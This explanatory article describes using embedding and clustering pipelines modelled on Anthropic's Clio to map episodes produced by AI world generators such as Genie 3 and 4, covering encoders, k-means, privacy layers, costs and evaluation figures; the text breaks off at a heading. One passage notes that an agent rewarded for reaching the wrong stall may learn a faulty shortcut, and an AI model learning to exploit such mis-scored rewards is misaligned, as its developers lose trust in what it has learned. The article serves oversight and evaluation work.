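# Embedding and clustering methods for mapping what a world generator produces

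## What is a world generator, and why cluster what it makes?

A world generator is a learned model that produces interactive environments, usually from a text or image prompt. Someone types a description of a place, the model draws a first view of it, and then each key press or mouse movement changes what the model draws next. Developers of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) want to train agents in these environments because a generator can make a new one in about the time it takes to write a sentence, much faster than human designers can build a game or simulator. But a developer can end up training an agent in a million environments that nobody has looked at.

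One proposed way to examine what a world generator produces borrows from text analysis, where Anthropic's Clio sorts and summarises people's conversations with the chatbot Claude. A model turns each recorded run in a generated world into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups runs with similar numbers, another model writes a short description of each group, and a person reads the descriptions.

### From a prompt to a playable world

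World generators belong to the wider family of world models. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. They write it as

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ summarises the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation (in a game, the next picture), $r_t$ is the reward and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. Given a situation and an action, the model returns probabilities for what comes next. Researchers use the term loosely, as Zidan and colleagues point out: some mean a component that helps one agent plan, others a general-purpose simulator. A world generator is a simulator, with its predicted pictures on a screen and a person or an agent at the controls.

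Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, takes a text prompt and returns a world the user can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second and 720p (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It generates frames one at a time, basing each on everything that has happened in the run so far. It has no explicit 3D model of the place, so if the user walks away from a building and comes back a minute later, it has to redraw the building from what it drew the first time. The worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. The user can also type in an event during a run, such as a change in the weather or a new character arriving.

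Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limits. An agent can directly perform only a narrow range of actions. Interactions between several independent agents are hard to simulate, real places are rendered with inexact geography, and text is often legible only when the prompt supplies the words. A run lasts a few minutes at most.

Newer systems have moved some of these limits. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the successor on 27 October 2026, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Genie 4 adds sound and lets the user steer the world in plain language while it runs. However, Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, still gives the length of a run as a few minutes, and warns that objects and visual details can drift, more noticeably in longer runs or after several complex edits.

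Other developers' systems now run for longer than the few minutes typical of the Genie systems. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes sessions with no preset end and names the simulation of embodied agents as one use. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) reports more than an hour of continuous generation at 720p and 60 frames per second without loss of quality. NVIDIA also has open models for interactive simulation, which Joshi (2026) presented in November in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*.

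These models drift because developers mostly train them to produce believable pictures, as *Programmable World Model* (2026) explains, and nothing in that training explicitly requires a lasting record of what exists where. A conventional game engine stores the fact that a door is locked, but a video model has only the earlier frames to go on, and a different door may look just as believable. *Programmable World Model* proposes having a small engine store such facts and the video model draw the scene from them.

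A world that is generated as the agent moves is never finished, so nobody can inspect the whole of it. Developers can instead record and study **episodes**. An episode is one run of an agent or user in one generated world, and it consists of frames, actions and any task text. Two episodes from the same prompt can diverge as early as the first street corner.

The developer also can't read the prompts instead, because what a model generates can differ from what the prompt asked for. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected oddities that viewers had spotted in Google's own demonstration footage. A second castle appears as the camera moves, a tower changes from square to round, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the published prompt asks for a bareheaded rider. These are casual observations and don't show how often such oddities occur.

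### Agents that practise in generated worlds

SIMA 2 is Google DeepMind's agent for 3D worlds. It runs on a Gemini model, takes in video frames and returns keyboard and mouse commands. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it on research environments and commercial video games, then tested it in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, which it had never encountered. It navigated to particular points of interest in both city and natural settings. The team presents this as a qualitative demonstration, and the agent did not learn from those runs.

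SIMA 2 first learned this way in an ordinary game, a Viking survival title called ASKA that the team had kept out of training. One Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable from the current situation, and SIMA 2 attempts them. A second Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts and repeats the process. To isolate the effect of practice, the team also ran this loop on a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of them at first and scored above 50 on every one by the end.

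In a further experiment, the team split a set of Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. The tasks were mostly about navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. After self-improvement in the urban worlds, the agent scored higher on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also beat its earlier version on most of the tasks in the natural worlds, where it had not practised.

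The team calls this a preliminary example, which seems right because the tasks were simple and the training signal came from a model's judgement of a video. The team tuned the scoring rubric to agree with human preferences, but on a small set of recordings. Genie 3 could not have supplied the score itself, since it receives no information about the agent's goal. Still, practice in one kind of generated world changed how the agent behaved in another kind. If useful habits carry over like that, bad ones presumably can too, so it matters what the training worlds contain.

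Clustering will matter more as the number of generated worlds grows. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) treats text-to-world systems as a way to widen the distribution of environments an agent meets, by creating new ones on demand. It proposes judging those environments by their validity, controllability, consistency and verifiability, and a person or an automated system has to check for these properties.

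### Fifty thousand hours

Suppose a developer records a million three-minute episodes, or 50,000 hours in total. One person watching full-time at normal speed, 2,000 hours a year, would need 25 years to see them all.

The figure is a low estimate. The SIMA Team collected five independent human ratings for each game recording, because raters do not always agree on whether the agent succeeded. Watching each of the million episodes five times would take 250,000 hours. If each episode lasts an hour, which newer generators allow, watching them all just once would take a million hours.

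The obvious approach is to have people inspect a sample. *POSEIDON* (2026) does this for a large collection of automatically built scientific tasks (code-based exercises, not 3D worlds). After an automatic check, human auditors examined 600 environments without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample was drawn at random in proportion to scientific discipline, task type and difficulty, with at least ten environments from every combination of discipline and task type in the collection.

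For generated worlds, watching a random sample of 600 three-minute episodes would take 30 hours, which is feasible and would answer some questions well. A kind of world that makes up a tenth of the output would appear about 60 times. However, a sample this size can easily miss rare cases. If one episode in 10,000 has a certain fault, the full million contains about 100 of them, but the chance that a random sample of 600 includes at least one is $1 - 0.9999^{600}$, or about 6%. Stratified sampling helps only if the developer already has categories to stratify by. *POSEIDON* had disciplines and task types, while video episodes have little besides their prompts.

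Another approach is to have agents inspect the worlds one at a time. *WorldAuditBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find anomalies in 3D scenes, with 213 tasks in 13 environments that run in conventional engines. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) tries to make such inspection more efficient. It trains a small model on the recorded searches of a much larger one, Gemini 4 Argon, in 55 worlds with planted anomalies. It keeps a search only if the search's report matches the planted anomalies one for one. It also tries swarms of small explorers, and a large model that reviews their recordings.

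This is a serious alternative for finding broken worlds. But the training method relies on an engine that holds the true state of the world, which a purely video-based generator doesn't have. Auditing a million worlds also produces a million reports, which someone would still have to sort into kinds.

### Embed, group, describe, read

The clustering proposal starts with the sorting. In an invented episode, the prompt is "a covered market in the rain" and the task is "go to the stall with the green awning". The agent sets off and looks away for a moment. When it looks back, the awning has turned red and another stall further along now has a green one. The agent walks to that stall, and the scoring model gives it 80 out of 100.

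An encoder is a model that turns an image, video or text into a vector. Given the episode, it returns a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, called the episode's **embedding**. Items that the encoder treats as similar get nearby vectors, so the embedding of a second market in the rain should be close to that of the first, and the embedding of a desert canyon should be far away.

A common measure of "close" is **cosine similarity**, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

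$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In a two-dimensional example, the first number might measure how much a scene looks like a market and the second how wet it is, though real embeddings rarely have such tidy meanings. The market episode sits at (4, 3), a rainy street with a few stalls at (3, 4), and a storm at sea at (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5. For the market and the street, the products of the matching numbers add up to 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 5×5, gives 0.96. For the market and the storm, the sum is 15, which gives 0.6. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so a vector at (8, 6), which points the same way as the market episode, has a similarity of exactly 1 with it.

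Next, an algorithm groups episodes with similar embeddings. Each group is a **cluster**, and the average of its embeddings is its **centroid**. A cluster that held only the market and the street would have its centroid at (3.5, 3.5), which is not the embedding of any actual episode. Suppose the invented episode ends up in a cluster with 4,200 others.

*Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) grouped individual frames by running k-means on their embeddings, with 20 clusters. K-means is an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centroids. With the paper's own encoder, frames from physically close positions ended up together. The paper contrasts this with a representation that fails to separate states with different causes and consequences. So the groups depend heavily on the encoder, even in small worlds where the researchers knew the agent's exact position. Single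 frames are also much simpler than whole episodes with a task attached.

In the third step, a language model receives some episodes from the cluster, or text about them, and writes a cluster description, such as the title "Finding a named stall in a market" followed by two or three sentences. Finally, a person reads the description. If the million episodes fall into 1,000 clusters and each description is 60 words long, the whole map is 60,000 words. Reading it would take about four hours, compared with 50,000 hours to watch all the episodes.

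One reason to cluster the worlds is to learn which kinds are common. Cluster sizes show this directly. The market cluster, for example, holds 4,201 episodes, or 0.42% of the total. A developer who finds that most of the map is city streets and that almost nothing happens indoors can change the prompts.

Faulty worlds are harder to find on such a map. The awning changed colour in only a few of the episode's 4,320 frames, and an encoder that compresses all of them into one vector may barely capture the change. The episode then falls into a cluster of ordinary market walks, with a description that doesn't mention awnings. Faults that spoil the whole picture, such as smeared textures or warped buildings, are more likely to form their own cluster.

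A generator can also produce worlds that teach something unintended. The agent in the example earned 80 points for reaching a different stall from the one it set out for. One such episode is noise, but if the same thing happens in thousands of episodes, the agent may learn that any green awning is good enough. Each of those episodes looks fine on screen, with a market, a walk and an arrival. The fault is in the relation between the task, the events and the score, so if the encoder processes only the frames, the clustering algorithm has no information it can use to group those episodes together.

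## How do usage-clustering tools such as Clio work, and what carries over to worlds?

Clio has a language model answer a question about each conversation, then embeds the answer instead of the conversation itself. Its results therefore depend less on what the encoder happens to capture. If the question is about the task, conversations with similar tasks end up near one another, but the same conversations group quite differently when the question is about the user's prompting style.

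*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) gives two main reasons for building the tool. People send Claude millions of messages a day, more than any team could read, and many of the messages are private. A developer with a million generated episodes also has too many to read, but whether privacy is a concern depends on who wrote the prompts.

### From a sample to a map

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations, and the sampling method affects the map. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of selection. At other times they sampled Claude's replies and kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation, which favours long conversations. Worlds can likewise be sampled by episode or by frame. In a random sample of frames, each frame is 20 times as likely to come from a given hour-long episode as from a given three-minute one.

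Clio then extracts facets. A **facet** is a question asked about every item, such as "what is the agent asked to do?" A program can compute the simplest ones, like the number of turns in a conversation. For the others, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads the conversation and answers in at most two sentences. Clio supplies the opening words of some answers. For example, every answer about the user's request begins "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", so the answers differ mainly in content.

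The text encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each answer into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors into up to several thousand clusters. Tamkin and colleagues regard the conversations as a continuum, so some borders between clusters are bound to be arbitrary. They keep the exact number of clusters secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity they could hide before it formed its own cluster.

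Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of Clio for *Urania* because Anthropic had not released the code. They aimed for about 150 conversations per cluster. At that size, a million episodes would make nearly 6,700 clusters. If each cluster had a 60-word description, the descriptions would total 400,000 words and take about 27 hours to read.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes each cluster using summaries of the conversations, without reading the conversations themselves. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries closest to the cluster's centroid that k-means assigned to other clusters. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, with instructions to bring out what distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.

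Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that nobody has to read thousands of descriptions in a row:

1. Clio embeds the name and description of every cluster and uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, few enough for Claude to read together.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, looking also at the nearest clusters outside it.
3. Claude merges duplicate proposals from different neighbourhoods.
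4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, with the list shuffled each time so that the order doesn't influence the choice.
5. Claude renames each category according to what it now contains.

The process repeats until the top level is small enough. For a hierarchy of $L$ levels, the target number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each step:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

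With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 at the top, each level has $(10/1000)^{1/2}$, or one tenth, as many clusters as the level below it, so the middle level has 100.

Analysts can explore the result as a tree, opening a broad category to see the narrower ones inside it, or as a two-dimensional map. The UMAP algorithm makes the map by reducing the 768 numbers to two, and is designed to keep neighbours together. This reduction affects only the display, because Clio has already formed the clusters from the full vectors. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, for example to see where Spanish conversations are common, and can follow how a cluster changes over time.

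### One question about a Roblox game

WildChat is a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it and published some of the results stage by stage. In one conversation, a user asks about Jailbreak, a game on the Roblox platform. The user wants to know why their crew would want ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online, compared with when they aren't, and rules out generic answers about improving skills. Clio processes the question as follows:

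- **Summary:** the user wants reasons why their crew in Jailbreak might play ranked matches against top crews, beyond generic skill improvement.
- **Base cluster:** "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".
- **Middle level:** "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies".
- **Top level:** "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

The summary is the first step to lose information, because it turns a comparison between two times of day into a question about playing strong opponents. The base title describes what remains reasonably well. The middle level adds sports business, and a reader couldn't tell from the top-level title that it covers a question about Roblox. Higher-level titles also aren't always broader. A question about creating a character for Minecraft has the same title at the base and at the top, "Assist with video game development,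 from coding to creative design".

Much the same would probably happen to the market episode. Its summary might be "The agent is asked to walk to a particular stall in a covered market", its base cluster might be about finding stalls, and its top-level category might be navigation. The awning's change of colour would be lost at the first step, before any clustering, unless one of the facets covered objects that change.

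### What the 94% measures

Tamkin and colleagues first checked each step separately by hand. They reviewed 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. Summaries of long episodes in which an agent does many things seem likely to have similar omissions.

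They then checked 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. The titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters made from random conversations and 96% of those made from flagged ones. They also checked 1,094 assignments higher up the hierarchy, where 97% of the titles were accurate.

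If the 3% carried over, about 126 of the 4,201 episodes in the market cluster would not belong there. That hardly matters to a developer who wants to know how common markets are, but it could matter a lot to one looking for a fault that affects 50 episodes.

In Clio's best-known result, a test of the whole pipeline, it put 94% of synthetic chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude then generated narrower topics within each one and wrote 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to one. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

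The 94% shows that Clio's small clusters rarely mixed the broad categories and that their descriptions were good enough for Claude to place them, but not that Clio would have found the 20 categories by itself. When Tamkin and colleagues let it build the top level unaided, they compared the result with the true categories by inspection and gave no accuracy score. Most of the groups looked sensible, but a significant share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

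The test also favored Clio in other ways. Claude both wrote and sorted the chats, and each chat started from a single topic, which real conversations often don't. The categories averaged nearly 1,000 chats each, so the score is weak evidence of how well Clio handles rare content.

Clio did worse on the kind of content that a safety team would most want to find. In a second test, which used 19,488 chats on 18 concerning topics such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness probably explains part of the drop, because it affected the sorting and made the test chats worse. Some categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, overlapped, which may also have lowered accuracy.

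The process is cheap for text, at an estimated \$48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about \$0.0005 each at 2024 prices. Extracting facets accounts for \$45 of that because it is the only step in which a model reads every conversation. Describing the clusters costs \$3.75, and building the hierarchy costs \$0.06.

### Anthropic Insights

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that in spring 2026, three outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) used it to run their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations.

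Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes two ways the tool handles the facets that the outside researchers wrote. If a facet is open-ended, such as "what task is the user working on?", the tool clusters the answers and Claude describes each cluster. If it is multiple-choice or numeric, the tool just counts the answers. Anthropic recommends counting to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

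*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study, applied 17 open-ended and multiple-choice facets to 249,834 conversations, producing 891 clusters and categories. The open-ended facet about what users wanted produced 185 clusters under nine broad headings. A multiple-choice facet sorted tasks by how serious a mistake would be, and 12% of the assessable conversations were classified as high-stakes. The tool also cross-tabulates facets, which showed that the high-stakes share rose to about 24% for legal and financial guidance.

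Cross-tabulation could help with the market episode. Suppose a developer adds the question "did the agent reach the object it set out for?" and counts the answers within each cluster. If the answer is "no" for 2% of navigation episodes but 30% of episodes in the market cluster, the difference would reveal the fault even though the cluster's description never mentions awnings. But somebody has to think of the question first, and the main reason to use clustering was that it might reveal faults nobody had thought of.

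The question also has to be worded so that the model labels conversations correctly. Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at first agreed with their labels only 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tuned the questions on the same conversations they used to score them. Even on ten new conversations, a labeller that is wrong a quarter of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 tries.

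They next ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. Their measure was normalised entropy,

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $p_i$ is the share of conversations that received answer $i$. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. A yes-or-no facet that splits 90 to 10 scores 0.47. The facet for the seriousness of a task scored 0.75, and the one for how users engaged with Claude's output scored 0.80. The measure catches questions that always get the same reply, but it can't tell whether the replies are right, and random answers would score close to 1. The trial run also led the researchers to lengthen three five-point scales to six points, because a scale with no middle value discourages the model from defaulting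 to it.

Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic explains that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its staff normally refine a question over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do that because each new dataset needed another privacy review. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets from the results because it went badly wrong, probably due to a badly phrased prompt. A developer of generated worlds could often catch such errors by reading 50 episodes and checking the answers.

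### Which privacy layers does a map of worlds need?

Clio protects users in four layers:

1. The prompt for each summary tells the model to leave out private information and proper nouns.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The prompt for each cluster description again forbids private information.
4. A model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

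No single layer is reliable. For instance, the summary of the Roblox question kept the name of the game, although Clio's standard prompt rules out proper nouns. Together the layers did well in an automated check of 5,000 conversations, which found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. For the 2026 studies, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every cluster by hand, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users but could not.

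Urania replaces these layers with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords, and a model then writes each description from the keywords alone. The guarantee compares any dataset $D$ with a version $D'$ that has one conversation more or fewer. For every possible set of results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

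where $M$ is the whole process and small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's conversation can raise the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.04. Published work on leakage, including Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, and Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, warns that cluster summaries can expose details of individual conversations and that withholding small clusters is not enough to prevent it.

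If a model wrote the prompts and agents made all the episodes, there are no users to protect, so the developer can drop the privacy protections. Summaries can name whatever is in the scene. Removing the minimum cluster size is especially helpful because a cluster of nine episodes in which the floor disappears may be the most useful one on the map. Readers can also open the episodes behind a description to check whether it is true.

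Clio already works like this in some settings. For public or synthetic data, it lets analysts open representative examples from each cluster, and Anthropic's safety team runs it without the size limits. In *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), a person looked at raw material from every cluster to choose varied training clips for a video generator from about 966,000 videos in 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, the reviewer saw five frames from each of 40 videos, which were selected at even intervals from the nearest to the centroid to the farthest away. Reviewing the resulting 200,000 frames was a lot of work but feasible, and it covered the edges of each cluster, where misplaced items are most likely to be.

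The privacy problem returns when prompts come from users, as they do when subscribers make worlds with Genie 4. Someone might type a friend's name and address, or upload a photograph of their child's bedroom. A text summary can leave out such details, but the frames would show them.

The nearest published parallel is a Google study of image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to make or edit pictures. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. They left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and kept $\varepsilon$ at or below 0.04. One cluster was "Polaroid-Style Photos with White Curtain Background".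 Nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral pictures involved people.

Nobody on the project looked at a user's image, and the pipeline analysed only text. The study therefore maps what people requested but doesn't show whether Gemini drew it. The researchers did get a hint by counting how often users discarded a picture and started again with nearly the same prompt. In the social and viral clusters, this was about twice as common as asking for a small change. Those users may have disliked the first picture, or just wanted another version.

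Mapping a world generator this way would leave the same gap. For example, it would put Genie 4's helmeted motorcyclist under bareheaded riders. A developer who wants to know what the generator produces needs a model to examine the frames, or a separate set of worlds, without user prompts, that people are free to open.

### Reading a video instead of a chat

Having a model examine the frames is the most expensive part of moving Clio's method to worlds. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, clusters the internal embeddings of a model that controls robots, then has a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, explain the clusters. The vision-language model receives the robot's command and ten frames from each five-second clip.

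At that rate of two frames per second, a three-minute episode supplies 360 frames. If each frame takes 250 tokens (the units of text and image data that models process and developers pay for), the episode comes to 90,000 tokens, compared with Clio's estimate of 1,300 for an average conversation and its prompt. The figure of 250 is an assumption, and the actual number varies by model. At the price Clio's developers paid for Claude 3 Haiku, \$0.25 per million input tokens, reading one episode would cost a little over two cents. A million episodes would cost about \$22,500, compared with \$488 for running Clio on a million conversations. If each episode lasted an hour, a million would cost \$450,000.

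The robot study avoids most of this expense by reversing Clio's order: it groups the clips first, then describes only the five nearest the centre of each cluster, a limit set by its computing budget. With 1,000 clusters of episodes, a model would read 5,000 episodes instead of a million, for about \$110 on the same assumptions. However, the developer has no facet answers to count across the whole collection. The groups also depend on whatever the encoder captures, with no question to steer it. And five clips from the centre show much less of a cluster than Clio's 50 random summaries from inside it and 50 from its surroundings.

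A developer could combine the two. A language model can answer questions about the prompt and task text for every episode at roughly Clio's cost, and a program can count actions and scores for almost nothing. The developer would then need the vision model only for questions about what appears on screen, and could run it on a sample of episodes.

Items can also be clustered without embeddings. In CALLIOPE, a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each item, proposes categories from the most frequent keywords, and sorts every item into one of them. Cohen and colleagues say that the items could be images or video, although they tested the method only on text. On a dataset of more than a million short utterances, a run cost about \$175, compared with \$40 for Urania. A judge was also better at working out which cluster a set of summaries came from when given CALLIOPE's descriptions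 rather than Urania's. For worlds, the extra sorting would add little to the cost, because the model would sort short summaries without going back to the video. But a model would still have to read every episode to write those summaries.

| | Conversations | Generated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One chat, about 1,000 tokens in Clio's estimate | One episode: 4,320 frames for three minutes, plus actions and any task text |
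| Facets | Request, language, level of concern, number of turns | Task, setting, what the agent did, objects that changed, whether the score fits the events |
| Summariser | A language model reads the whole chat | A vision-language model reads sampled frames and can miss what happens between them |
| Ground truth | Chats written to fit known categories | Worlds prompted from known categories, or engine-built worlds with a recorded state |
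| Cost per item | About \$0.0005 | About \$0.02 for three minutes of video, on the assumptions above |
| Opening raw items | Closed to most analysts | Open, unless users supplied the prompts |

Ground truth is harder to obtain for worlds than the table suggests, because a generated world may not match its prompt. Suppose a developer copied Clio's test by writing prompts in 20 known categories, generating the episodes and checking whether the pipeline recovers the categories. If a prompt asks for a forest and the result is mostly a car park, a pipeline that files the episode under car parks is right, but the test would count this as an error. Clio's own test had a mild form of this problem when Claude wrote poor examples of the concerning categories. A conventional game engine avoids the problem, because a developer could plant known faults in its worlds and count how many the map reveals.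 However, a pipeline that finds planted faults in an engine's tidy worlds may still miss the stranger faults that a video model makes.

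## How is a generated episode turned into numbers that can be compared?

A clustering algorithm works only with vectors, so two very different episodes with nearly the same vector will land in the same cluster. If the encoder is sensitive to lighting, the same task at noon and at dusk may land in different clusters. A developer can get a vector for the walk through the rainy market in four ways: average the embeddings of single frames, use an encoder trained on captioned videos, use one trained on videos alone, or have a vision-language model describe the episode and embed the description.

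### Averaging single frames

The simplest route needs only an image encoder, such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The developer encodes $T$ frames separately and averages their vectors:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

Averaging an episode's frame vectors loses the order of the frames, because a sum is the same in any order. Suppose a frame with a closed door has the vector (1, 0) and a frame with an open door has (0, 1). In one episode the door opens and then closes, so the frames are closed, open, open, closed. In another it closes and then opens, so the frames are open, closed, closed, open. Both episodes average to (0.5, 0.5), although the door ends up closed in the first and open in the second. The averages would differ only if the door were closed for a larger share of one episode than of the other.

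Averaging also dilutes brief events. A fault that shows in 43 of an episode's 4,320 frames moves the average by 1% of the difference between a faulty frame and a normal one. If the developer saves money by encoding only 32 evenly spaced frames, or one in every 135, the chance that the sample includes any faulty frame is about one in three.

Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *SemanticMoments*, try to recover some of the movement that averaging loses. For each patch of the picture, they also compute how much its features vary over time and whether the variation is lopsided:

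$$\mu^{(k)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t - \mu)^k, \qquad k = 2, 3$$

Here $f_t$ is the patch's feature vector in frame $t$ and $\mu$ is its average. These extra numbers can distinguish a moving door from a still one, but they are also sums over frames, so they don't depend on frame order either. In the door example, each feature is 0.5 above its average in two frames and 0.5 below it in the other two, so the second moment is 0.25 and the third is 0 for both episodes.

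### Eight frames and a caption

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Embed1* turns videos and captions into vectors that a program can compare directly. NVIDIA built it for footage of robots and self-driving cars. It processes a video as follows:

1. A vision transformer encodes each of eight frames separately.
2. The encoder strings the frames' features together and adds a marker for each frame's position in time.
3. A module called a Q-Former uses a small set of learned query tokens to gather information from all the frames. Each token takes a weighted mix of the features, with weights that depend on the content.
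4. The encoder pools the query tokens into one vector, which has 768 numbers in the two higher-resolution versions.

Because of the position markers, frame order can affect the vector. How much it does so depends on the training, in which the encoder learned from nearly 8 million videos with captions. Contrastive training pulls each video's vector towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the same batch. A usual form of the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

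$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between video $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. With $\tau = 0.05$ and two captions, similarities of 0.80 and 0.60 give the right caption a probability of 98%. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 give it only 55%. The loss therefore pushes hard on any two captions that are easy to confuse, but only if they appear in the same batch. A random batch will often contain a market and a canyon, and hardly ever the same door opening and closing.

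NVIDIA tested the encoder by retrieval. Given a caption, the encoder ranks all the test videos by similarity, and the score is the share of captions whose own video comes first. NVIDIA compared the 336-pixel version with two general encoders:

| Test videos | Cosmos-Embed1 | InternVideo2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT (general video) | 47.6% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| 1X (robots) | 61.5% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
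| OpenDV (driving) | 34.4% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Bridge (robots) | 24.5% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| RT-1 (robots) | 19.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| AgiBot (robots) | 7.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The general encoders do slightly better than Cosmos-Embed1 on general video and much worse on everything else. Cosmos-Embed1's advantage comes at least partly from its training pool, which includes other clips from 1X, OpenDV, Bridge and AgiBot. Even so, it ranks the right AgiBot video first only 7% of the time. NVIDIA doesn't list RT-1 among the training sources, so the model's 19.9% on RT-1 suggests that some of its retrieval ability carries over to new robot footage.

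A world generator can produce an underwater market or a city made of paper, and no training pool covers everything it might make. For unusual worlds, the general encoders' scores on robot video are probably the better guide. A developer could train an encoder further on captioned episodes from the generator, but it would still be least reliable on worlds unlike any in its training data, which are often the ones the developer most wants to notice.

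Low retrieval scores don't prove that clustering would fail. Retrieval requires the exact video to beat every other one, whereas a clustering algorithm can safely confuse two clips of a robot folding shirts. El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026), in *MVEB*, tested clustering itself. They ran k-means on the vectors from many video encoders and measured how well the clusters matched known categories with the V-measure,

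$$V = \frac{2hc}{h + c}$$

where $h$ is 1 if every cluster contains a single category and $c$ is 1 if every category falls into a single cluster. Of the 16 models that could run the whole benchmark, the best averaged 27.3 out of 100 on the two clustering tasks, even though k-means received the true number of categories. The same model averaged 59.2% on the classification tasks, where a simple classifier learned from eight labelled examples per category. The two kinds of task use different data, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a vector can contain a distinction that k-means doesn't group by.

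Long episodes are also difficult to encode, because NVIDIA optimised the encoder for eight frames at one or two per second, which cover only four to eight seconds. A three-minute episode would need between 23 and 45 clips of that length. If the developer averages their vectors, the order of the clips is lost, just as the order of the frames was before. Spreading eight frames over the whole episode instead leaves about 25 seconds between them, long enough for the awning to turn red and the agent to reach the wrong stall.

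### Predicting what is hidden

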